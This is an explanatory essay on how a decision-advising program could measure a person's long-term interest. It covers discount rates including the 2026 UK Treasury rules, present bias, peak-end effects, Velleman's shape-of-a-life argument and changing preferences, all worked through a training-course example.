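Parfit had an answer to the last of these. In his example, a boy starts smoking although he knows it may cause him great suffering 50 years later. Parfit concluded that if the boy's choice isn't irrational, we should call it morally wrong, just as it would be wrong to do this to someone else. The older man's suffering would therefore still count in full, but as a moral concern rather than as part of the boy's self-interest. I think this makes the view less useful for defining long-term interest, because a program would need a separate moral calculation to protect its user in old age.

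If the programmer uses these weights, both paths need the same ones. Suppose the new career changes the person more than the old job would, and the programmer gives later years a weight of 0.9 for the new career and 1.0 for the old job. The program would then compare 0.9 × 6.3 = 5.67 with 6.0 and record a loss of 0.33 in every later year, even though life in each of those years is better with the new career.

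### Separate the reasons for discounting

Discount rates often combine several reasons for giving later benefits less weight. For one person's interest, these reasons belong in different places.

| Reason | Example | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The person may drop out or die | The probabilities (E) |
| Growing wealth | An extra pound brings less when one is richer | The conversion of money into welfare (u) |
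| Weaker links | The person will have changed by 50 | The weights (w), if Parfit is right |
| Pure time preference | The benefit comes later, and nothing else | The weights (w), if temporal neutrality is wrong |

Raising the discount rate to account for uncertainty, as people often do, can make a program recommend the wrong option. With the one in four risk of failure considered earlier, the full-time course is worth +2.05, less than the part-time course's certain +2.4. If a programmer leaves out that risk and uses a discount rate of 2.8 per cent instead, the full-time course still comes to +2.05, but the part-time course falls to +1.5, although its outcome is certain. The program then wrongly recommends the full-time course.

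The error arises because a constant rate represents a risk that is the same every year and for every option. Few personal risks are like that. Most people who drop out of a two-year course do so within two years, and the risk of dying rises with age.

### The UK rule of February 2026

Governments have to choose a rate because the costs of a road or hospital come decades before many of the benefits. The UK's rule, set out in HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), uses a formula known as the Ramsey rule, after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, with an extra term for catastrophes:

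r = δ + L + μ × g = 0.5% + 1.0% + 1.0 × 2.0% = 3.5%.

- *δ* is pure time preference, which HM Treasury describes as society's impatience.
- *L* is catastrophic risk. It covers unpredictable events, such as natural disasters, that officials don't normally include when they assess a project. It also includes a small premium because projects tend to pay off most when people are already well off.
- *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.
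- *μ* is the elasticity described earlier. At 1.0, a 2 per cent rise in consumption cuts the value of an extra pound by about 2 per cent.

All of these numbers are uncertain. HM Treasury cites a plausible range of 0 to 1 per cent for pure time preference, estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for the elasticity, and past growth of between 1.7 and 2.2 per cent. The lowest of these values and the official elasticity of 1.0 give a rate of 0 + 1.0 + 1.0 × 1.7 = 2.7 per cent, and the highest values give 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 × 2.2 = 5.3 per cent. The training course would be worth +2.1 WELLBYs at the lower rate and +1.2 at the higher rate, so the advice is the same at both.

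For effects on health and life, the February rule drops the wealth effect and keeps the other 1.5 per cent, because rising incomes don't reduce the welfare that an extra year of life brings. A benefit that the 30-year-old receives at 90 has a weight of 0.15 at the standard rate and 0.44 at the health rate.

Those weights also reflect lower rates after 30 years, of 3.0 per cent for standard effects and about 1.3 per cent for health. HM Treasury lowers the rates because growth and the other values are uncertain so far ahead. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. For a benefit in ten years, the average of the two weights is 0.76, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.8 per cent. For a benefit in 100 years, the average is 0.19, which corresponds to 1.7 per cent. The single rate is closer to 1 per cent over a century because the 5 per cent case then adds almost nothing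 to the average.

Only part of the official rate makes sense for one person. Its allowance of 1 per cent a year for catastrophes amounts to about an 18 per cent chance of losing everything by year 20, which is far too high for most healthy 30-year-olds and too low for many people of 85. A program should use the person's own chance of survival instead. If its forecasts already include death, it should also leave out the 1 per cent, or it will count the same risk twice.

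### What the 2026 review changed

HM Treasury commissioned two economists to review the rule. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended a rate of 3 per cent for all standard projects over the first 30 years, including health and environmental ones. They lowered expected growth to 1.5 per cent, raised the elasticity to 1.25 and kept pure time preference at 0.5 per cent. They also subtracted 0.5 per cent for rare economic disasters, since the prospect of a deep slump is a reason to save more now. The formula then gives

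0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

Freeman and Groom treated this figure as a guide. They compared it with the yields on inflation-protected government bonds, their own survey and the practice of other countries, and settled on 2 per cent. They then added 1 per cent for *systematic risk*, the risk that a project does badly at the same time as the whole economy.

For a project whose benefits are greatest in bad times, such as preparation for a pandemic, they would instead subtract 0.5 percentage points from the 2 per cent, giving a rate of 1.5 per cent. A private equivalent is insurance against losing one's income. It pays out when money is most valuable to the person, so its average payout in pounds understates how much it improves their welfare.

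Their main principle was that a discount rate should reflect only timing and systematic risk, with everything else included in the estimate of each year's benefits. They criticised the old catastrophe term for combining the risks of humanity ending, individuals dying and a project becoming obsolete without specifying how much each contributed. The same principle works well for a person, because a program that keeps risk, wealth and timing separate can show its user which of them produced the answer.

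The review would also end the separate discount rate for health. Officials would convert each year's health benefits into money, then discount the money like any other benefit. If the money value of health rises by 2 per cent a year, discounting it at the old 3.5 per cent is almost the same as discounting health itself at 1.5 per cent, because 1.035 ÷ 1.02 = 1.0147. Freeman and Groom accepted that the old method was "not strictly incorrect" but objected that it made treating all departments consistently harder. An adviser with a single client doesn't have that problem, so they can discount welfare directly.

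They noted that some accounts of welfare set pure time preference at zero and that there is little good evidence for any other figure, but they still recommended 0.5 per cent. They would also stop officials from showing results at several discount rates, because they think the government should have one best view of social welfare. That rule may suit a ministry, but a program that advises individuals has no comparable authority to choose the rate for them, so it should show the range of rates over which its advice holds.

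The Treasury announced a lower rate in September 2026 (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026) and updated the *Green Book* for the new approach on 28 October. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. These include the cut to 3 per cent and a review of the rate every five years. The current official figures for health are therefore those in the October guidance, because the February tables came before these changes. The training course is worth +2.0 WELLBYs if one applies the 3 per cent rate directly to welfare, though there are good reasons not to.

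### Why a money rate is wrong for welfare

Suppose the 30-year-old consumes £20,000 a year and this grows by 2 per cent a year, to about £29,700 in year 20. With an elasticity of 1, an extra pound in year 20 brings only 67 per cent as much welfare as an extra pound now, so it makes sense to discount the pound. But a point of life satisfaction is already a measure of welfare, and its value doesn't fall as the person gets richer. A program that discounts WELLBYs at a rate that includes the wealth effect therefore undervalues later years.

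Interest is another reason to prefer money sooner. At 5 per cent, £100 invested today becomes £163 in ten years. But people can't invest a pleasant evening now to get more pleasant evenings later. As a participant in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* points out, people can't trade, save or bank health as they can money.

The same participant offers a choice between two lives. The first has 0.8 QALYs a year for ten years, and the second has 1.0 a year for five years and then 0.3 a year for five. The first totals 8.0 QALYs and the second 6.5, so the second scores higher only at an annual discount rate above about 20 per cent. He thinks many people would accept slightly worse health now for better health later. If so, they treat health differently from money, and some may even want later years to count for more than earlier ones, which would require weights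 above 1.

Another participant in the York Health Economics Consortium discussion attributes discounting to human nature, since people generally want good things soon and put off unpleasant ones. He mentions impatience and the worry that circumstances may change before the benefit arrives. Only the second is clearly a reason to give later benefits less weight, because the fact that impatience is common doesn't show that acting on it is good for people.

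Using an ordinary bond yield as the discount rate in a welfare calculation is another error, because the yield includes compensation for inflation, which does not affect a 0–10 scale. HM Treasury tells officials to remove inflation from their figures before discounting and never to add the inflation rate to the discount rate.

If someone wants the result in pounds, the value of a WELLBY must rise over time. Under the official updating rule described earlier, income growth of 1.5 per cent a year multiplies that value by 1.015^1.3 each year, an increase of about 1.95 per cent. Discounting the pounds at 3 per cent then amounts to discounting welfare at about 1 per cent, and the course is worth about £36,900. If the value of a WELLBY stayed at £13,000 for 20 years, the course would be worth only £25,700.

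### Discounting that reverses a choice

Under *exponential* discounting, where the rate is constant, a person's preference between two options does not change just because time passes. Suppose a person discounts at 20 per cent per period and can have 10 units of welfare at one date or 15 units one period later. Valued at the earlier date, the later option is worth 15 ÷ 1.2 = 12.5 units, against 10 for the earlier one. This ratio is the same whether the earlier date is five periods away or immediate, so the person prefers the later option in both cases.

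The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that other patterns of discounting can lead people to abandon their own plans, if they measure delay from the present. Someone who foresees this can bind themselves in advance, or choose a plan they expect to follow.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie found that such reversals are common in animals and people and that a *hyperbolic* curve describes them well. A simple version is value = amount ÷ (1 + delay).

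| When the person chooses | Value of 10 units | Value of 15 units, one period later |
|---|---|---|
| Five periods before the 10 units | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 | 15 ÷ 7 = 2.14 |
| One period before | 10 ÷ 2 = 5.0 | 15 ÷ 3 = 5.0 |
| When the 10 units are available | 10 ÷ 1 = 10.0 | 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 |

When the 10 units are five periods away, the person prefers to wait one more period for 15. When the 10 units are available immediately, they take them. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the extra period of waiting matters much less when it follows five others than when it is the only one.

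David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) uses a simpler pattern, now known as *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting. It gives the present full weight, multiplies everything later by a number β below 1, and also discounts later periods exponentially. With β at 0.6 and no exponential discounting, 10 units in the future count as 6 and the 15 units that come later count as 9, so the person plans to wait. When the 10 units become available, they count in full while the 15 still count as 9, so the person takes the 10. If β is above two-thirds, the person waits. This extra weight on the immediate moment is *present bias*. In Laibson's model, people can protect themselves from it by putting their savings where they can't get at them quickly.

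The UK discount rate falls because of uncertainty, not impatience, but it can also produce a reversal if officials restart the schedule at each new appraisal. Under the February rule, £103.20 in year 41 is worth more than £100 in year 40, since the rate between those years is 3 per cent. Eleven years later, the two dates are 30 and 29 years away, the rate between them is 3.5 per cent, and the £100 is worth more. A program can avoid this by attaching each rate to a calendar year and changing it only when there is new evidence.

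### How strong is present bias?

Recent estimates of β differ a good deal. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) combined 81 estimates from 62 papers and found an average β of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. The overall figure was 0.87 after a correction for researchers' tendency to publish strong results more readily than weak ones.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) found a much smaller bias, with an average β of roughly 0.95 to 0.97. It combined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide money or work between an earlier and a later date.

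The methods probably explain part of the difference. Experiments with money are hard to interpret because someone who takes £10 today may not spend it today, and someone who can't borrow cheaply may have a good reason to want it now. Experiments with work are a better test because the effort is unpleasant when the person makes it.

Even a small bias can have a large effect if someone faces the same choice every day. Suppose that applying for the training course takes a day and lowers life satisfaction by 3 points that day. Each day's delay also postpones the better job, which means losing 0.3 points for one day out of the 20 years. With β at 0.87, applying today means a loss of 3 point-days, while applying tomorrow seems to mean a loss of 0.87 × (3 + 0.3) = 2.87. The person decides to apply tomorrow. The next day the figures are the same, so they put it off again. After a year they have lost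 0.3 × 365 = 109.5 point-days, or 0.3 WELLBYs, to avoid losing 3 point-days.

With β at 0.95, applying tomorrow seems to cost 3.14, so the person applies today. The tipping point for β is about 0.91, between the two published averages. A program that predicts whether someone will apply therefore needs an estimate of β for people like them, and can't rely on the general finding that people are present-biased.

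### Does present bias belong in a person's interest?

Suppose the person asks a program every morning whether to apply. If the program's definition of their interest includes β = 0.87, it will recommend every morning that they apply tomorrow. The advice matches how they feel each time, but following it leaves them worse off by their own daily ratings.

There is good reason to treat present bias as an error about one's interest. The welfare score for the day already includes the misery of filling in the form, and β gives that misery extra weight only because the day is today. The person also rejects that extra weight at every other time. Last week they wanted to apply today, and next week they will wish they had. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin therefore judged such choices by a long-run standard with β set at 1.

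Not everyone accepts that the long-run view is more accurate. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) discusses the possibility that people appreciate an experience fully only when it is close, and overthink it from a distance. Someone who plans a year of 5 a.m. runs from a warm kitchen may be wrong about how bad the runs are. If so, the plan used the wrong welfare scores, and a programmer should correct them for the runs at every date rather than add a special weight for whichever run is next.

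The program should include present bias when it forecasts what the person will do. If the bias makes them likely to put off the application or skip classes, the program should lower its estimate of the chance that they will finish the course. The program could also suggest a deadline, or a deposit that the person loses if they miss it. Bentham's distinction between perceived and real interests applies here, because β helps predict what people will do but doesn't define what is good for them.

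Exponential pure time preference is harder to dismiss as an error. Someone who always discounts their own future by 2 per cent a year never reverses a plan because of it, so their earlier and later choices don't conflict in the same way. Any objection has to rest on temporal neutrality itself. A cautious program would set all weights to 1 by default, let the user enter a discount rate, and show how much later welfare that rate would lead them to give up.

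A program should also consider that a person who keeps putting off the application might not want the course. If present bias is causing the delay, they should be willing to sign up today for a course that starts in a year and accept a penalty for withdrawing. If they refuse that offer, the forecast of 6.3 for the new job may be wrong.

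## Check whether a life's welfare is the sum of its years

The totals so far add up yearly scores, which is correct only if a year's contribution doesn't depend on the years before or after it. A year scored 6.3 would have to add 6.3 whether it follows two years of hard study or two years of holiday, and whether the next year brings a promotion or a divorce.

A life's welfare can be the sum of its years even if earlier years affect a later year's score. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) ask the reader to imagine a series of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, the overall suffering is the sum of the pains. Someone who gets used to the needle will feel less pain on the ninth day, so that day gets a lower pain score, but the scores still add up. Addition fails only if an equally strong pain counts for more or less because of what happens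 on other days.

### When the total is a sum

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out what one has to assume in order to add. They start with moment-by-moment ratings of pleasure and pain, on a scale where 0 is neutral, and ask how to rank whole experiences. They propose three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch of time makes an experience neither better nor worse.
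- Making any moment more pleasant never makes the whole experience worse.
- Replacing part of an experience with something better makes the whole better, whatever comes before and after that part.

They prove that a ranking meets these conditions (plus a technical continuity condition) if and only if it comes from a sum over time. The sum uses a function v, with v(0) = 0, to convert each moment's rating u(t) into a value. The total is the integral ∫ v(u(t)) dt, the area under the curve of these values. The conversion is necessary because the ratings might only rank the moments. If the ratings are cardinal, so that raising two experiences by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which is better, the total is ∫ u(t) dt. The yearly formula with equal weights does the same calculation in steps of one year.

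If a life's welfare is the sum of its years, the order of the years makes no difference. The course's two years at 5.0 and 18 years at 6.3 add up to 123.4 whether the bad years come first or last.

Because the proof works in both directions, anyone who denies that the total is a sum must reject at least one of the conditions. The easiest to doubt is that improving one part always improves the whole. Kahneman and colleagues accept that this fails for activities. Whether a strenuous walk makes a better afternoon than reading a book depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They therefore apply the condition to ratings, which should already include the effect of the morning. A program that gave "walk" a fixed score would miss that effect, but one that predicted how the person would rate a walk after tennis could still add up the ratings.

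The proof applies only after someone has decided that pleasure and pain are the right standard, and it is not meant to show that nothing else matters. A desire theorist or an objective list theorist has to decide separately whether its conditions hold for their own yearly scores.

### Two lives with equal totals

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that a life's welfare is not the sum of the welfare in its years. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. For example, the first life might score 4, 6 and 8 in three equal stages, and the second 8, 6 and 4. Both add up to 18, but he thinks most people would call the first life better. Dorsey (2015) uses the term "shape of a life hypothesis" for the general idea that lives are better when welfare rises over time.

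Velleman claims only that this verdict is reasonable to consider, which is enough for his argument because strict addition would rule it out from the start. He adds that nobody who reads the opening chapters of a biography thinks they limit how badly the life could turn out. If welfare were additive, a happy childhood would set such a limit, because it would be like money in the bank, insuring the whole life against later disasters.

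The philosopher Michael Slote explained such cases by giving more weight to what happens late in life. Velleman replies that a politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else, would probably be indifferent. He would care if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow rise, or that the earlier one would come just before a downfall.

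Velleman concludes that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A politician's years of toil were worthwhile if they led to an election victory, but unnecessary if he instead won the lottery and retired, even if he is just as well off from day to day in both cases. Similarly, the same ten unhappy years of marriage may be wasted if they end in divorce and a happy second marriage, but may be the foundation of later happiness if the marriage recovers.

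On this view, a person has two kinds of interest, one in being well off at each moment and one in having a good life, and neither can be calculated from the other. A dying person could therefore reasonably refuse a treatment that would give them a few more good weeks if it would also give their life a worse ending. A program that adds up welfare would recommend the treatment whenever the extra weeks scored above the zero point.

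### Two ways to keep the sum

One reply is that people who prefer the improving life aren't imagining equal scores. They may assume that success feels better after hardship, or that misery feels worse to someone who remembers better days. If so, the scores they imagine aren't 4, 6, 8 and 8, 6, 4, and the sum can explain their preference. Velleman considers a version of this reply, in which people assume that the highs and lows of maturity are more intense than those of childhood. He answers that people wouldn't give that as their reason, but would just say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. The reasons people give are weak evidence, since people often don't know what has influenced their judgements.

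Levine suggests in *happiness over the course of life* that we hope our own happiest times are still to come, and that this hope may also affect how we judge other people's lives, even finished ones.

In practice, people who worked hard to get the new job may already include their pride in their life-satisfaction ratings. Adding a bonus for the improvement would then count the same benefit twice.

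The other reply is that the better life contains a separate good, such as achievement. The politician who wins the election has achieved what he worked for, while the lottery winner has not. A list theorist can add, say, 3 points for the achievement and still calculate welfare as a sum. The politician's life is then better because its total is higher.

Velleman considers a similar reply from desire theorists, who could say that the repaired marriage fulfils an earlier desire that the divorce frustrates. He imagines that throughout the ten bad years you also had an equally strong wish to start again with someone new, but never acted on it. Each ending then fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other, yet he still prefers the repaired marriage because it rewards your efforts. This is a good objection to counting desires, but a weak one to a list that includes achievement, since achievement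 is more or less rewarded effort. The list theorist would still have to explain why a life that improves through luck alone seems better, if it does.

### Longer pain, better memories

Psychologists have tested how people judge whole experiences, using episodes much shorter than a life. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the student then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Each student used a different hand for each trial, and half did the long trial first. They then chose which trial to repeat.

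Twenty-two of the 32 (69 per cent) chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. The students had recorded their discomfort during the trials on a scale from 0 to 14. Seventeen of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end of the long trial chose to repeat it, compared with only five of the other 11. In a replication without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

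The researchers' explanation, now known as the *peak-end rule*, is that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments, and mostly ignore its length. Suppose discomfort is 8 for the first 60 seconds and then falls steadily to 4 over the next 30.

| Trial | Sum of discomfort over time | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 × 8 = 480 | (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 |
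| Long | 480 + 30 × 6 = 660 | (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6 |

The long trial is worse by the sum and better by the peak-end rule.

Colonoscopy patients show a similar pattern. In one study, they rated their pain every minute during the procedure. Kahneman and colleagues report that patients' later ratings of the total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their peak and final pain, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

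*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in this group and 2.5 in the other. Afterwards, this group rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others.

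The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain to less. Average pain and total duration did not differ detectably between the groups, so the patients with better memories may not have suffered more overall. Of these patients, 53 per cent returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Armitage (2025) calls the difference significant in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, but it became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

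A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found that the peak-end effect is large and stronger than the effect of duration. Scharbert et al. (2025) report more mixed evidence outside the laboratory, citing studies in which neither peaks nor ends mattered once researchers controlled for the average. For whole days, the average may be the better guide. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study of three national samples in which the average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how people later judged a day, and endings hardly mattered. It is therefore not safe to assume that people remember a 20-year career by its worst month and its last one.

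### Is the person's interest in the experience or the memory?

The cold-water experiment shows that two options can rank differently by how they feel at the time and by how they are remembered, but not which ranking matches the person's interest. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake, partly because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would prefer to keep a hand in the water. But they also see a difficulty for doctors, because few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet most who had been through both versions of a procedure would probably choose the longer one again. They say there may be no straightforward answer to which preference should count.

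Memory can't be the only standard for welfare. In another example from Kahneman and colleagues, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock every time, so he is indifferent between them, but he is better off with the one that doesn't hurt him.

Memories affect later experience, and an ordinary sum can include that effect. Suppose extending a procedure with a milder ending adds one minute of pain at 2 points but prevents ten minutes of dread at 1 point before the patient's next appointment. The longer procedure is then better by 10 − 2 = 8 point-minutes, so memory doesn't have to be a separate standard. But a program should not extend the procedure secretly. Armitage argues that patients would consider the extra pain important enough to be told about, although telling them might weaken the effect.

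These experiments are also a reason to doubt the preference for improving lives, which might come from the same habit of judging something by how it ends. But when Kahneman and colleagues described the long and short trials side by side, people almost always chose the short one, whereas many people still prefer the improving life when they compare Velleman's two lives side by side.

### Add a bonus for improvement

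A simple way to make improvement count is to add up the scores and, if the last score is higher than the first, add b points for each point of the increase.

| Scores | Plain sum | With b = 0.1 | With b = 0.25 | With b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4 | 18 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 18 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| 4, 5, 8 | 17 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 19.0 |

The third life has a lower total than the declining one, but ranks above it when b is greater than 0.25. In general, an improving life ranks above one with no improvement when b is greater than the gap between their totals divided by the size of the rise.

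The bonus weight b has to stay below 1. In a life that improves, making the first year one point worse lowers the sum by 1 and raises the bonus by b. With b at 1.5, the program would recommend a worse first year, because each point lost would raise the total by 0.5.

The main drawback is that the program can no longer evaluate years separately. With b at 0.5, a score of 4 then 6 comes to 10 + 1 = 11, which is better than 6 then 4.5, which comes to 10.5. Adding a third year at 4 to both brings the first sequence to 14 and the second to 14.5, so the ranking reverses even though the added year is identical. The program therefore has to compare whole paths, and with three possible levels a year there are about 3.5 billion paths over 20 years.

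The calculation also depends on the past, which cancels out in a plain sum, so the programmer has to choose where it starts. The gruelling version of the training course scored 3.0 for two years and lost to the job by 0.6. If the calculation starts at age 30, the course brings a rise of 3.3 and the job brings none, so the course wins when b is above 0.18. If it starts in childhood, with a score of 4, the course ends 2.3 points above the start and the job 2.0 points above it. The course's extra bonus is then only 0.3b, which can't make up for the 0.6 while b is below 1.

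If the rule also deducted b points for each point of decline, it would become a weighted sum in which the first year counts 1 − b and the last year 1 + b, so the program could evaluate years separately again. But this weighting is close to Slote's view that late years matter more, which Velleman rejects.

Such a bonus would not satisfy Velleman, who holds that the value of a life can't be calculated from its scores and their order. Suppose one person gets the new job because of the course, while another finishes the course, finds it useless and gets the same job through a cousin. Their yearly scores are the same. To treat them differently, a program would need to record which events led to which, and someone would have to decide how many points a rewarded effort is worth. The least disruptive way to do this is to add a separate entry for achievement, provided the ratings don't already count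 it.

The dispute doesn't change the advice for the original course. Counting from age 30, its lead over the job is 3.4 + 1.3b and its lead over the part-time course is 1.0 + 0.9b, so any bonus for improvement increases both leads.

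## Allow for wants that change

The 6.3 in the training-course case is the score the person would give after retraining. By then they may want different things than they did when they enrolled at 30. If so, a program that uses 6.3 evaluates the course by standards the course produced.

Suppose the new job pays better than the old one but leaves people with problems to think about in the evenings. The 30-year-old values free time, so they mind this. After retraining they would love the work and enjoy the evening problems. The evenings are the same, but the two selves score them differently. Compared with the present job:

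| Who scores years 3–20 | Pay | Evenings | Yearly score | 20-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | +0.2 | −0.3 | 5.9 | −3.8 |
| Later self | +0.2 | +0.1 | 6.3 | +3.4 |

Both selves agree on the value of the old job and the two years of study. The present self's total is therefore −2.0 − 18 × 0.1 = −3.8, while the later self's is the original +3.4.

A fixed welfare function takes a description of a year and returns one score. Here the same description has two scores, one based on each self's wants, and the option chosen determines which self will live through the year. The program therefore needs as inputs both what will happen and whose wants to use.

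Some changes of taste don't cause this problem. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines someone who prefers lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream by Friday. If a friend asks on Monday what to deliver on Friday, the answer should be chocolate. The person wants to enjoy their food all week, and only which food they enjoy changes. A hedonist can treat most changes this way, by forecasting how pleasant each year will feel. The problem remains for desire and life satisfaction theories, because the two selves judge the same evening by different standards.

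### Hare's three kinds of want

The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished three kinds of want in *Moral Thinking* (1981):

- *Now-for-now*: what I want now for now. The 30-year-old wants this evening free.
- *Now-for-then*: what I want now for later. The 30-year-old wants to have free evenings at 45.
- *Then-for-then*: what I shall want later for later. At 45, the person will want to spend the evening on a problem from work.

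The 5.9 reflects now-for-then wants, and the 6.3 reflects then-for-then wants. Hare thought that a prudent person would satisfy their now-for-now and then-for-then wants and let these override any conflicting now-for-then wants. His view is plausible in his example of a boy who wants to be a train driver when he grows up. If he has no interest in trains at 40, few people would say he is worse off for working in an office.

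### Ideals, parenthood and low expectations

Other cases make the earlier wants harder to dismiss. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. Years later, he asks her to revoke it.

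Parfit compares this with a smoker who asks a friend to promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can refuse when the smoker later begs for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. But the older Russian is of sound mind, and people of sound mind can normally release others from promises made to them. His wife may still feel bound, because she made the promise to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists.

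If she is right, a now-for-then want can sometimes override a then-for-then want. But the case is better evidence about promises than about interests, because the young man wants the land to go to the peasants for their sake, and a calculation of self-interest would leave that want out.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices such as having a child, and calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes what a person values. Pettigrew, who spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt, had watched this happen to friends. They ranked time with friends above time with a child until they became parents, when the order reversed. A program could predict his satisfaction as a parent from the ratings of existing parents, but those ratings come from people parenthood has already changed.

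Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry in 2019 about nudges, which steer people towards an option by changing how a choice is presented. As Pettigrew explains in a later article, people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

*Adaptive preferences* are wants that people have fitted to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to be content with very little, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum objected for the same reason to relying on the wants of women brought up to think they deserve less than men.

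For example, suppose a girl whose family keeps her out of school rates her life at 4 because she badly wants to go. By 30 she has stopped wanting an education and rates her life at 6. Measured by her then-for-then wants, she has gained 2 points, although she has only given up.

Elster distinguished this from learning. People who have learned from experience usually keep their new preference when the old option becomes available again, while people who have merely adapted tend to switch back. A program could ask the woman what she would choose if a school offered her a place tomorrow. But if she doesn't know what studying would be like, her answer may still reflect her low expectations.

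### Use present wants

The simplest rule is to score every future year by what the person wants now. In the training-course case this gives −3.8, so the person should keep the job. The 30-year-old has to decide, and it is hard to see why wants they don't have should affect the decision. Under this rule, an adviser also can't defend a drastic change by saying that the person will be pleased with it afterwards.

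Nagel holds that a reason one will have later is already a reason now. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* says that objectivists typically accept this view, while subjectivists are divided. It argues that we are sometimes justified in treating future reasons as having authority now, partly because we often fail to recognise what we currently care about. For example, the 30-year-old may be attached to free evenings but care more about being happy at 45 than they realise.

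The rule gives the wrong answer when present tastes are irrelevant to the later event. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a pension scheme offers Erik a free trip to a theme park when he is 90 if he pays in an extra £50 now. He would love the rides today but probably won't at 90. If he scores the trip by his present tastes, he will pay the £50. Pettigrew's brother made a similar mistake when he refused to learn to like broccoli because he hated it and didn't want to end up eating it.

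### Use the wants held at each time

Hare's rule scores each year by the wants the person has in that year, so the course's total is 3.4 higher. The argument for it is that year 15 goes well or badly for whoever lives through it. The rule also gives the same total whether the person calculates it at 30 or at 50, which is useful in a definition of long-term interest.

But the rule assigns no value to working towards a goal. Pettigrew imagines Chinara, who wants to have written a novel but cares little for the process of writing. She also expects to stop valuing the achievement once the book is finished. She would never get what she wants in the year she wants it, so the rule assigns no value to writing the novel. Pettigrew thinks writing it would be perfectly rational, because every day she would be working towards what she values most at the time.

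The rule also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. It favors any change of wants that raises later scores enough, so following it can mean accepting an unjust society that one could have improved. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you would happily drop it for values that are easier to satisfy.

Some people use a different test, which is whether they will be glad they did it. Pettigrew shows that this test compares the wrong things. Suppose a laboratory offers two menus, with scores for each dessert after taking the pill:

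| Menu | Lemon sorbet | Chocolate ice cream | Dessert served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 8 | 9 | Sorbet |
| Pill B | 1 | 2 | Chocolate |

Pill A is clearly better, since you would get a dessert you rate at 8 instead of one you rate at 2. This is true even though you would wish you had the chocolate after pill A and be glad you didn't get the sorbet after pill B. A program should compare the two scores and ignore what each later self thinks of the dessert they didn't get.

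### Count only stable wants

A program could count only the wants the person would have under every option. In the training-course case, both selves value the extra pay at +0.2 a year. They disagree about the evenings, so the program leaves those out. The course then scores 18 × 0.2 − 2.0 = +1.6.

But the rule recommends the course because it leaves out the 30-year-old's main objection. The rule does worse with parenthood. Pettigrew would want sleep and free time whether or not he adopted, but he would love a particular child only if he had adopted them, so the program would count what he would lose by adopting and leave out most of what he would gain.

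Stable wants can also be shaped by adaptation. A woman who has learned to expect little may want little under every option now open to her, so those wants would pass the test.

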